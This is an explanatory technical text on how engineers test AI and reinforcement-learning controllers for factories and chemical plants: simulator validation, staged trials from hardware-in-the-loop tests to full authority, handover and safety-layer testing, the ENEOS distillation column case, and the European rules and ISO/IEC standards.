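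Figures from industry are scarce and hard to interpret. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports Siemens's claim that PepsiCo used a digital twin to identify up to 90% of potential problems before physically changing its factories. The figure can only include problems that somebody eventually noticed, and it concerns factory changes in general rather than AI controllers. Daniel Scuzzarello, the Siemens executive in the same article, says there is no reliable way to guarantee that a simulation covers every situation on a real factory floor. He says this against his commercial interest, since he sells simulation software.

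### How training exploits a flawed simulator

Reinforcement learning makes missed failures more likely because it favours any behaviour that earns a high reward in the simulator, including behaviour that only works because of a simulator error. Suppose a reactor simulator lets the coolant temperature fall by 10 K within a second, while the real chiller needs a minute. During training, the controller sometimes lets the tank run hot, which speeds up the reaction and earns more reward, and then cools it with a burst of cold coolant. This always works in the simulator, so the training algorithm shifts the policy towards it, even though the cold coolant would arrive too late in the real plant.

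The same thing can happen with simulated people. If simulated workers always step aside when a robot approaches, a controller can learn to drive the robot straight at them because this saves time.

Further tests in the same simulator can't reveal the problem. A falsification search would try warmer and richer feeds, but the simulated chiller would keep the tank from overheating each time, and the robustness scores would show a comfortable margin. If engineers ran ten times as many scenarios, they would get the same wrong result and become more confident in it.

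Choosing among finished controllers has a similar effect. Suppose a company trains 100 controllers that are all equally good in reality, and the simulated success rate of each one is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The controller with the highest simulated success rate will appear about 5 points better than it is. Repeating its test in the same simulator gives the same inflated result, because the error comes from how that controller interacts with the simulator's flaws.

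A falsification search can also exploit simulator flaws, but it tends to produce false alarms, whereas training in a flawed simulator tends to produce missed failures. The search looks for the lowest robustness score, so it tends to find places where the simulator is too pessimistic, such as a contact calculation error that sends two touching parts flying apart. When a controller does far better in simulation than any conventional one, or alternates rapidly between extreme commands, engineers should look for a simulator flaw before trusting the result.

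### Measured losses of performance

Several recent studies measured the gap between simulation and real equipment. Most of their figures concern lost performance, such as higher costs or less accurate control. Testers have more need for figures on failures that the simulation missed, but there is much less evidence about those.

Lademann and colleagues analysed a learned controller on the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network supplies the production area and the building from a boiler, a heat store and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the controller selects which units run and whether the store charges or discharges. If a buffer tank leaves its permitted temperature range, the usual rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back within limits. The table compares the two controllers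 over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| Measure | Rule-based, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rule-based, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below the target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average running time of the gas units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
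| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cost 18% less than the rule-based one and kept closer to the target temperature. On the real network, it cost 4% more and its shortfall was about three times as large. A company that relied on the simulation to choose between them would probably have picked the wrong one.

The simulator correctly predicted the rule-based controller's shortfall of 1.1 K, but its prediction for the learned controller was far off. A simulator that matches the plant under one controller may therefore not match it under another. The learned controller ran the network unusually, keeping the heat store in constant use, switching it often between charging and discharging, and never starting the second gas unit. This may have exposed simulator errors that did not show up under the rule-based controller, although the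 study did not test that explanation.

The trial also lasted only three days, and the two real runs began at different temperatures. Whether the simulation missed a failure depends on the requirement. If the company had allowed a shortfall of at most 2 K, the learned controller would have passed in simulation and failed in the plant, but the researchers set no such limit. Their table doesn't show how often the rule-based controller had to take over, which would have been a more direct count of failures.

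*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) studies a hydraulic cylinder that presses against a stiff spring. A learned policy adjusts the two gains of a conventional force controller 100 times a second. The researchers trained one version of the policy only in simulation and another in simulation and then on the cylinder, and compared both with fixed gains. The table gives the root-mean-square force error in newtons when the target force oscillates with an amplitude of 300 newtons.

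| Controller | 0.5 swings per second | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation, then on the cylinder | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Trained only in simulation | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Fixed gains | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 13.0 |

At one swing per second and above, the controller trained only in simulation had 13–17% more error than the one with hardware training. On the real cylinder, it wasn't noticeably better than fixed gains at any speed. This happened even though the simulator, a neural network fitted to recordings from the same cylinder, had prediction errors over 100 times smaller than those of the standard equations for most quantities.

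The comparison favours the hardware-trained version because it received extra training on top of the simulated training. Maitan and colleagues also give only one figure per speed, without repeats. The study therefore supports training on hardware more than it measures the simulation gap. Measuring that gap would require the same controller's error in simulation and on hardware.

### Failures that the simulation did not show

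In the actuator study, Maitan and colleagues also used simulated runs to train a filter that slightly corrects the valve command when the force is about to become unstable. On the real cylinder, the filter kept the force stable even when they chose the gains at random, but it could not prevent instability when the proportional gain exceeded 100. They suspect that the simulated runs contained too little measurement noise, or that 100 corrections a second were too few. They had to restrict the gains for the rest of the training.

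*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) reports a similar problem with delays. The researchers trained a policy for two mobile robots that collect finished parts from two machines and take them to a drop-off area. The policy issued 20 commands a second during training, and the researchers tested it at other rates.

Sending commands more often helped in simulation, but the real robots did not benefit in the same way. In the harder of two simulated layouts, raising the rate from 10 to 120 commands a second increased deliveries from 8.0 to 9.9 per run and reduced collisions from 0.4 per run to none. In the easier layout, the simulated robots never collided at any command rate. The real robots in the easier layout handled more parts at 40 commands a second than at 20, but fewer at higher rates, and at 120 a robot brushed the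 side of a box. In the harder layout, the real robots handled slightly fewer parts as the rate rose from 20 to 60.

The researchers attribute this to a timing mismatch between sensing and commands, and to further delays. The robots' laser scanners scan about 34 times a second, so at 120 commands a second the policy acts on the same scan three or four times. However, the simulated test also limited the scanners to this rate, so repeated scans alone can't explain the difference. The delays in communication, position estimation and low-level control, which the simulation left out or idealised, are more likely causes.

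The brush with the box is the study's only collision on real hardware, and it comes from a single run. Ten simulated runs without a collision only rule out a collision rate above about 26%, so the real and simulated rates might be the same. But the simulator counts a collision as soon as the safety circles around two objects overlap, even if the objects don't touch, and it recorded none in the easier layout. This makes it more plausible that the simulator missed a failure.

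Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, give a clearer example from a laboratory rig, a motor-driven cart that has to keep a pole upright. They trained one controller on a simplified linear model that ignores friction, among other things. It balanced the pole in simulation but failed on the real rig. This change from pass to fail is a missed failure in the strict sense, but the rig is much simpler than a factory.

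Simulators can miss a whole class of failures when they leave out the rules for how decisions are executed. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) studies this problem in dispatching, the choice of which job a free machine should do next. In many training simulators, every job the controller chooses starts. In a factory, the job may be blocked in the company's software, the material may not be physically ready, or a person may override the choice. This information often reaches the controller too late.

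Hoss and Klarmann simulated one machine with all three kinds of disturbance and two simple dispatching rules, earliest due date and shortest processing time. They did not test a learned controller or a real plant. With a moderate information delay, about 62 choices per run were invalid, roughly one for every four jobs completed. A simulator without these disturbances would have shown none. Hoss and Klarmann chose the disturbance rates, so the figure illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate its size in a real factory.

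They then added software that watches for news during the 0.85 time units between the choice and its execution, and cancels the choice if something has changed. The table shows the average weighted lateness of the jobs. Its second column, calculated from the delay ranges, gives the share of delays short enough for the news to arrive within those 0.85 units.

| Information delay | Delays under 0.85 | Lateness without the software | Lateness with it |
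|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 100% | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 54% | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 14% | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The software also records why each choice failed. At the moderate delay, about 16 of the 62 invalid choices were avoidable, because news of the obstacle had arrived before the job was due to start. The software eliminated all of these. The remaining failures had causes that nobody could have seen in time, so better training would not have prevented them. An engineer who sees only a list of failed jobs can't tell which were avoidable and may retrain a controller when the problem is a slow data connection.

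### Fitting the simulator to plant data

The most direct remedy is to adjust the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the plant's records. Engineers feed the recorded commands into the simulator and compare the simulated states with the measured ones. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result the offline replay error:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖x_sim − x_real‖²

where T is the number of time steps and the sum runs over all of them. A fitting program changes the parameters to make E as small as possible, and engineers then check the result on records that the program didn't use. For a reactor near its unstable operating point, they should restart the replay from measured values every few minutes. Otherwise a tiny error in the starting temperature grows until even a good simulator looks useless.

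A simulator can match the plant's records and still have wrong parameters. Suppose the tank thermometer reads 2 K low, unnoticed. In ordinary operation, the measured difference between tank and coolant is 30 K, while the true difference is 32 K. The fitting program compensates for the extra cooling by setting the jacket's heat transfer coefficient 6.7% too high, and the simulator then matches the records perfectly. On a hot day, the measured difference rises to 60 K and the true one to 62 K. The simulator now calculates as much cooling as a true difference of 64 K would provide, about 3% too much. This error is dangerous because it overstates the cooling near the plant's limit, where there are no records to reveal it.

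The Darmstadt simulator showed signs of a similar problem. After fitting, it reproduced total electricity to within 6% and total gas to within 5% over a two-day check. But several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. Totals are also a weak test, because too much heat in the morning and too little in the evening can cancel out.

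When the simulator's equations leave out an effect, engineers can train a neural network to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's. The correction's accuracy depends on the training data. Maitan and colleagues recorded their data while a stable controller was running the cylinder, which protected the equipment but provided little information about unstable motion. Plant records have the same bias because operators try to keep the plant away from its limits. The correction also becomes outdated as equipment ages or when somebody replaces a pump.

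### Varying the parameters and the simulator

When engineers can't determine a parameter exactly, they can vary it. In training, researchers call this domain randomisation. Each run has a slightly different friction, mass, delay or noise level, so the controller can't rely on any single value. In testing, engineers include the uncertain parameters in the scenario and use a falsification search to look for the plausible version of the plant that the controller handles worst.

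Engineers should set the ranges as carefully as those of the operating envelope. Ranges that are too narrow leave out the real plant. If they are too wide, the search reports failures in plants that could not exist, and training produces a sluggish controller that tolerates all the variation but does not perform well on any plant. The tests should also use wider or different ranges than training, because otherwise they only confirm that the controller can handle the conditions it was trained on.

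Varying a simulator's parameters doesn't help with effects that have no parameter. Abdalwhab and colleagues added realistic errors to their simulated robots, including 10 centimetres of noise in the position and 1 centimetre in the laser distances. The simulation still predicted that faster commands would help, because none of this noise represented the delays missing from the simulator.

A second simulator with different equations can reveal some of these omissions. If the two simulators predict different outcomes for a scenario, at least one of them is wrong, and a real trial of that scenario is particularly informative. Agreement is weaker evidence because both simulators may omit the same thing. Suppose each simulator misses 20% of real failures. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same failure in only 4% of cases. If half of each simulator's misses come from a shared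 omission, such as a textbook model without foam, and the rest are independent, that figure rises to about 11%.

Xu and Tran also ran the cart controller from the simplified model in a second, more detailed simulator, where it balanced the pole with nearly the same movements as before. It still failed on the real rig, so the agreement between the simulators was misleading. In the second simulator, the cart had gone slightly beyond the 0.2 metres it was allowed to move from the centre, which was a small warning. A tester who looked only at the pole would have recorded a pass, while a robustness score for the cart's position would have been negative.

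### Validating the simulator for a stated purpose

No simulator is accurate in every respect, so engineers should validate it for a particular decision. For the stirred-tank reactor, they might need to judge whether the tank stays below 370 K when the feed is no warmer than 308 K and the jacket has lost up to 20% of its heat transfer. This determines which quantity has to be accurate (the peak temperature), under which conditions, and how much error is tolerable. The Darmstadt simulator may have been accurate enough to estimate a gas bill, but not to predict the supply temperature under the new controller.

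The engineers then compare simulated and real peak temperatures in runs that they did not use for fitting. If the largest difference is 3 K, they can allow for it when they judge each simulated run. A simulated peak below 367 K counts as a pass and one above 373 K as a failure. Anything in between is unresolved and needs a better simulator or a real trial. To pass, a run therefore needs a robustness score at least as large as the simulator's error.

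The 3 K is also an estimate. Even if conditions stay the same, the next run has a 1 in 21 chance of producing a larger error than any of the previous 20. Conditions near the limit are usually different, because the comparison runs come from a plant that was operating safely.

A simulator that works well for training may also be inaccurate where testers need it. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research in which models that were most accurate in high-reward conditions produced better controllers than models that were equally accurate in all conditions. Such a model would be least accurate when the controller does badly, and those are the conditions testers want to examine.

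### Combining simulated and real trials

Real trials are expensive, so engineers want to learn as much as possible from each one. If they run the same scenarios on the plant and in the simulator, they can use the simulator to correct for chance in which scenarios they happened to sample. Statisticians call this method control variates.

Suppose engineers want to know the reactor's average peak error, where peak error is the largest distance from the target concentration during a run. They choose 20 scenarios at random from the operating envelope and run each on both the plant and the simulator. They also run 100,000 other random scenarios in the simulator alone.

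| Runs | Average peak error (kmol/m³) |
|---|---|
| 20 scenarios on the plant | 0.34 |
| The same 20 in the simulator | 0.31 |
| 100,000 scenarios in the simulator | 0.28 |

In the simulator, the 20 chosen scenarios were 0.03 harder than usual, so the plant's average of 0.34 is probably too high as well. The engineers subtract this difference multiplied by a slope b:

b = ρ · s_real / s_sim

Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results, and s_real and s_sim are their standard deviations. If ρ is 0.8, s_real is 0.10 and s_sim is 0.08, then the slope is 1 and the corrected estimate is 0.34 − 0.03 = 0.31. The simulator's constant error of 0.03 on the paired runs does not affect the estimate, because the method only uses differences between simulated results.

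The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². With n paired trials and plentiful simulation, the estimate is therefore as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ²)

real trials alone. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 paired trials carry the information of 20/0.36, or about 56. At 0.3, they carry the information of 20/0.91, or about 22, which hardly repays the work of building a simulator. These figures assume that engineers know the slope. If they have to estimate it from the same 20 trials, the numbers fall to about 52 and 21.

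The correlation is uncertain too. With 20 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the trials could be equivalent to anywhere from 29 to 127. The calculation above also needs the correlation across scenarios for a single controller. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a sim-to-real correlation coefficient for comparing different controllers. A high value means that controllers that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, which helps engineers choose between them.

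A simulator whose results have a 0.8 correlation with real outcomes can still miss many real failures. In the earlier table of 10,000 scenarios, the correlation is about 0.8, and the simulator misses one real failure in five. Failures occur in 1% of those scenarios. At that rate, 20 random plant trials have an 82% chance of containing no failures. Engineers then can't calculate a correlation, because the real outcomes are all the same.

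The correlation may also not hold at edge conditions. In ordinary operation, the plant and the simulator respond to the same causes; for example, a slightly warmer feed raises the temperature in both. Near the limits, the plant's behavior can depend mainly on effects that the simulator may not model, such as a chiller reaching its capacity or a tank starting to foam. If 18 of the 20 paired trials are ordinary and two are at the edge, the ordinary ones almost entirely determine the correlation. Calculating a separate correlation for the two edge trials wouldn't help, because with only two pairs of different values it is always exactly 1 or −1.

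Applying the ordinary correction near the plant's limits can make the estimate worse. If the true correlation there is zero but engineers use the slope for a correlation of 0.8, the correction only adds noise, and 20 real trials give an estimate about as precise as 12 would without it. Engineers should therefore run as many of their real trials near the limits as safety allows and calculate the correlation there separately. If it is low, they should estimate performance near the limits from the real trials alone.

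## What tests come between simulation and full operation?

Testing an AI controller near a real plant's limits is dangerous, so engineers work up to it in stages. At each stage, they replace another simulated part with the real one or let the AI control more of the plant's operation.

| Stage | What is real | Who sets the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed code against a simulated plant | the controller's final software | AI controller, in simulation |
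| Hardware-in-the-loop test | the software and the control hardware | AI controller, in simulation |
| Virtual commissioning | the automation software of a whole line, often with its hardware | AI controller, in simulation |
| Shadow mode | everything | operator or existing controller |
| Advice | everything | operator, who can accept the AI controller's proposal |
| Limited authority | everything | AI controller, within narrow limits |
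| Full authority | everything | AI controller, within the operating envelope |

Companies may merge or skip some of these stages. A language-model supervisor that changes a target once an hour needs less hardware testing than a learned controller that moves a valve twice a second.

### From the final code to the whole line

Researchers often train a neural network in one programming language, and engineers then convert it to run on the plant's computer. The conversion can introduce errors that no simulation of the original network would reveal, such as two inputs in the wrong order or a temperature in degrees Celsius when the network was trained on kelvin. Engineers can find most of these by feeding a few thousand recorded measurements to both versions and comparing the commands. They should also run the converted version in a closed loop, because near the reactor's unstable operating point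 a small rounding difference can grow from one step to the next.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control hardware to a simulated plant. In factories this hardware is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a repeating cycle. In *PLCBench* (2026), a study of attacks on PLCs, a program called a bridge writes simulated sensor readings to the PLC, reads the commands after the PLC has run its program, and advances the plant simulation. Before any experiment, the researchers check this loop with a known sensor state and confirm that they can reset both the PLC and the simulation. Because the bridge sends the readings as data, a bench like this doesn't test the sensor cables. Testing them would require equipment that imitates the sensors' electrical signals.

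Bench tests run in real time, whereas an ordinary simulation can pause the plant until the controller responds. Engineers can therefore use the bench to find out whether the controller is fast enough. If the PLC's cycle lasts 50 milliseconds and the neural network sometimes needs 60, the plant will receive an outdated command in some cycles.

Running in real time also limits the number of tests. A search with 300 runs of a 30-second reactor scenario takes two and a half hours, but 300 ten-hour batches would take 125 days. Engineers therefore choose the scenarios that had the lowest robustness scores in earlier simulations. They also add hardware faults, such as a power cut mid-batch.

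Virtual commissioning tests whether all the parts of a line work together before engineers build or convert it. They connect the line's automation software, including start-up sequences, operator screens, alarms and interlocks, to a simulator of the whole line. They may discover that the AI controller keeps sending commands to a conveyor in maintenance mode, that two programs set the same valve, or that the operator's screen doesn't show which controller is in charge.

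It is still unclear how far virtual commissioning can replace physical tests. NIST's *Super Intelligence (SI) for Manufacturing*, a research plan updated in November 2026, includes a comparison of the two. The title follows a September 2026 executive order directing American agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### Trials on the real plant

In shadow mode, the AI controller receives live measurements and calculates commands, but the plant doesn't carry them out. Engineers compare the commands with those of the operator or the existing controller. This is the first stage with real sensor errors, feedstock and weather, so engineers can also check whether the measurements stay within the ranges in the network's training data.

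Shadow mode can't show how the AI controller's own commands would change the plant. Suppose the AI controller's commands call for slightly too much cooling at every step. The existing controller keeps the tank at the right temperature, so the log shows only small differences between the two controllers' commands. If the AI controller had been running the plant, the excess cooling would have added up.

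At the advice stage, an operator reads each recommendation and either enters it by hand or rejects it. The plant now responds to the AI controller's decisions, so engineers can compare its response with the simulator's prediction. However, operators reject the recommendations that look most dangerous, so the trial doesn't show what those would have done. Operators may also approve the rest out of habit. If they enter a setting only every 15 minutes, the trial provides no evidence about oscillations that develop within seconds.

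With limited authority, the AI controller sends its commands directly, and ordinary software keeps them within narrow limits. For example, it might be allowed to set the coolant temperature within 2 K of the conventional controller's setting, and only during the day shift. Fast oscillations and conflicts with neighbouring control loops can now appear, but the limits keep their effects small. If the commands are at a limit 40% of the time, engineers learn little from the trial about what the controller would do without that limit, so they should check how often this happens before they widen the range.

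Under full authority, the controller can use the whole operating envelope, with the safety layer still in place. Failures that occur only with a large command, a rare combination of conditions or slow wear over several seasons can first appear at this stage. Operators also get less practice in manual control, which may make it harder for them to take over.

### Where a late sensor message would first appear

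Suppose the reactor's thermometer sends its readings through a network gateway that delays them by 3 seconds when traffic is heavy. Suppose also that, near the final operating point, an uncorrected temperature deviation grows by 10% per second. In heavy traffic, by the time the controller receives a reading 3 K above the target, the tank is already about 4 K above it.

| Stage | Sign of the delay |
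|---|---|
| Simulation | none, unless engineers included the delay in a scenario |
| Deployed code | none, because readings come straight from the simulator |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | the simulated tank overshoots, if the bench includes the gateway and heavy traffic |
| Virtual commissioning | the same overshoot, if the set-up includes the real network and the traffic of the other machines |
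| Shadow mode | late time stamps in the log, but no effect on the tank |
| Advice | hardly any, because the operator takes much longer than 3 seconds to act |
| Limited authority | small temperature swings |
| Full authority | larger swings that may trip the interlock |

The delay would therefore first appear in the hardware-in-the-loop test, if the bench is realistic. A team that skipped this test could see good results for months in shadow mode and at the advice stage, then encounter the swings as soon as the controller acted directly. The team could still find the delay in shadow mode by comparing when each reading left the thermometer with when it arrived.

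### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

At its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for the rubber. Weather changes disturbed the column too much for conventional control to manage. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

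The project with Yokogawa began in August 2020, when the business still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed the learning algorithm in 2018, then tried it on a three-tank water rig and a simulated chemical plant. The team trained the controller for the column in a simulator, which was built from plant data according to Control Global and from the plant's design information according to Yokogawa (2022). The team may have used both. None of the published accounts gives the simulator's accuracy.

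Engineers then tested the controller on past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and on live data. They checked whether its control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training it. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and, when they accepted one, typed the valve settings into the control system.

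The AI controller ran the column directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have set the valves about 3,360 times in that time. Fixed rules limited the controller's commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control. The companies report that all the product met its specification, and Control Global reports that nobody had to take over. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

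After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures varying by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. The company reports 40% less steam use than under manual control, but this covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. In the 2026 account, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says that the controller has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

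The accounts disagree about whether the controller stayed the same. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown. The customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. If the controller changed then, the 35-day trial tested an older version.

All these results come from the two companies and their staff, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. The professor who comments on the results in both announcements works at the institute that helped develop the algorithm. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says the model was verified with reference to the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability. But a manager from each company had served on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind for plant safety. Tanoguchi also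 says companies carry out their own inspections and third-party guidelines are still needed. The only outside check in these accounts came from the research firm IoT Analytics, which searched public sources to confirm that this was the first adoption of its kind but did not examine the controller's performance.

Even at face value, 35 days without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about one every 12 days, at 95% confidence. Four years without a failure rule out a rate above about one every 16 months, provided the controller did not change.

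None of the accounts describes an automated search for failing scenarios, tests with simulated sensor faults or sticking valves, an estimated failure rate, or a timed handover to conventional control. They also don't include how many recommendations the operators rejected or how often the rules limited a command. The review of past problems comes closest to a stress test, but recorded measurements don't change in response to a new controller's commands. The companies may have run further tests without publishing them.

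### Testing the handover

A handover succeeds only if a monitor detects the problem, the switch works, and the conventional controller can recover the plant from the state the AI controller left it in.

Testers look for the latest moment at which a handover still succeeds. Suppose the reactor's interlock trips at 370 K and the tank is warming by 0.5 K per second. The conventional controller needs 12 seconds to stop the rise, during which the tank warms another 3 K. A 3-second message delay adds 1.5 K, so the monitor has to hand over at a reading of 365.5 K or lower. With a threshold of 367 K, the switch would work as designed, but the tank would still reach 371.5 K and trip the interlock. Engineers should repeat the test with a fouled jacket and warm coolant, because those conditions also weaken the conventional controller.

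A conventional PID loop that has been on standby for a week may have accumulated such a large integral term that it opens the valve fully as soon as it takes over from the AI controller. To prevent this, engineers usually make the standby loop follow the active command, so that its first command equals the AI controller's last one. But if that last command was wrong, starting from it delays the correction, so the tests should include handovers after a bad command.

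Repeated switching is another danger. If the monitor hands over at 365 K and returns control as soon as the tank cools below that, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. The temperature can then keep swinging even if each controller is stable on its own. Engineers can reduce this risk by returning control only below 358 K and after at least ten minutes. After a third handover in one shift, they can also keep the AI controller off until someone has examined the log. To test these rules, they simulate a disturbance that holds the tank near the threshold for an hour and count the switches.

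An AI controller can also fail without giving an unusual command. A frozen program that keeps repeating its last command looks the same as a controller with nothing to correct. A watchdog in the PLC can detect this by requiring the program to change a counter every second. On the hardware-in-the-loop bench, engineers can stop the program, unplug its network cable or make it send an invalid number, and measure how long the switch takes each time.

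### Testing the safety layer

Engineers test the safety layer with the most harmful commands the control system can send. They apply a signal that imitates a tank temperature reading above 370 K and measure how long the feed valve takes to close. They also check that the AI controller can't change the safety settings or restart the plant after a trip.

Even an unchanged safety layer protects the plant less well if the new controller needs it more often. Suppose an interlock fails to act in 1 of every 100 cases. Engineers can expect a dangerous failure about once a century if the old controller needed the interlock once a year, but about every eight years if the AI controller needs it once a month.

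### Release criteria

Engineers should set the criteria for each stage before they see its results, because a team that has worked on a controller for years will be tempted to excuse a near miss. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) cites a proposed list for evaluating reinforcement learning in process control: nominal performance, stability, perturbation to the system, initialisation, hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), training duration, practicality and specialisation. Several of these concern the training method, so a company also needs criteria for the finished controller. The next table lists possible criteria for the reactor, with illustrative figures.

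| Before moving to | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | No failures in 30,000 random simulated runs, and every score in the automated search is larger than the simulator's error. |
| Shadow mode | The controller misses no cycle in 72 hours on the bench, and every handover keeps the tank below 370 K. |
| Advice | Over four weeks, fewer than 1% of measurements lie outside the training ranges. |
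| Limited authority | Operators accept at least 95% of recommendations over three months, and engineers can explain every rejection. |
| Full authority | Over three months, commands are at a limit less than 5% of the time, and the controller causes no safety trips. |

The criteria should also state which results send the controller back to an earlier stage.

### When to repeat the tests

A change to the controller or the plant can invalidate earlier test results. *PLCBench* repeats its bench check whenever a change to the PLC program, the data connections, the process model or the reset procedure could affect the experiment. A factory can similarly repeat its tests after any change that could affect their results.

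| Change | What may no longer be valid | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | all results for the old policy | every stage, starting with simulation |
| New feedstock | the operating envelope and the simulator's parameters | simulator validation and scenario search, then shadow mode with the new feed |
| Replaced sensor | the scaling, delay and noise of its readings | hardware-in-the-loop test, scenarios with faults in that sensor, then shadow mode |
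| New PLC or network | timing and data connections | code comparison, hardware-in-the-loop test and handover |
| New interlock limit | the margin for a handover | handover and safety layer |

A controller that keeps learning during operation would need constant retesting. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that continuous improvement undermines verification because the system's behaviour changes after testers have examined it. The simplest solution is to freeze the network after testing.

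Gradual changes such as fouling have no clear date after which to repeat the tests. NIST's plan therefore includes comparing the system with a synchronised digital twin to detect drift. If engineers validated the reactor simulator with an allowance of 3 K, they could repeat the tests once real and simulated peak temperatures differ by more than that.

### What rules and standards require

As of December 2026, the main European rules and international standards require evidence of safety, but they don't prescribe a fixed set of simulated scenarios for AI controllers.

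The EU's Machinery Regulation, which sets health and safety requirements for machines, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Manufacturers would have had to follow the technical requirements of both this regulation and the AI Act, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, manufacturers can show compliance through standards written for the AI Act until new standards exist.

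The AI Act's own high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in other regulated products. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds the provider has defined in advance, but doesn't require simulation. The requirements for machinery may be similar, since the Commission has to reflect the same part of the Act in them.

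Whether an AI controller is high-risk depends partly on whether it counts as a safety component. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation, but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. These two provisions don't mention separate safety equipment, so a controller that saves steam could fall into either group, depending on whether an assessor considers its failure alone or together with the interlock that would stop the plant.

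IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for the process industry. They apply mainly to the safety layer, and to an AI controller only if it performs a safety function. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the second edition of IEC 61508 as current and the third as expected in early 2027. The second edition recommends process simulation as one technique for validating software, but companies can justify using others. According to the IEC summary, the software part of the third edition adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems.

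ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in its first part and complete robot cells in its second. It requires companies to show that the protective measures work, which they can do through inspection, measurement and practical tests. It doesn't prescribe simulation tests for learned policies.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI most directly. It has sections on virtual and physical testing, on detecting when to switch away from an AI system, and on supervision that keeps a system within safe limits. According to ISO (2024), its scope includes conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, which is the arrangement at ENEOS Materials. As a technical report, it gives guidance, not requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. The third part, with examples, was a committee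 draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Simulation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | not prescribed; evidence of safety required |
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | not prescribed; tests against predefined metrics required |
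| IEC 61508 | second edition current, third in preparation | recommended among other techniques |
| ISO 10218:2025 | published | not prescribed; evidence for the robot cell required |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | published as guidance | discussed, not required |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | in preparation | not yet settled |

In the introduction to the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, Su and Lee (2026) write that AI models often perform well in the laboratory but have difficulty in production with system integration, real-time performance and use across several factories. The roadmap is a research overview by more than 50 authors and sets no test requirements.

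NIST's research plan may eventually contribute to standards for language-model supervisors. According to the plan, existing verification and validation practice does not address the nondeterministic behaviour of frontier models and AI agents. NIST plans to build a test bench for such agents, starting with the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant.
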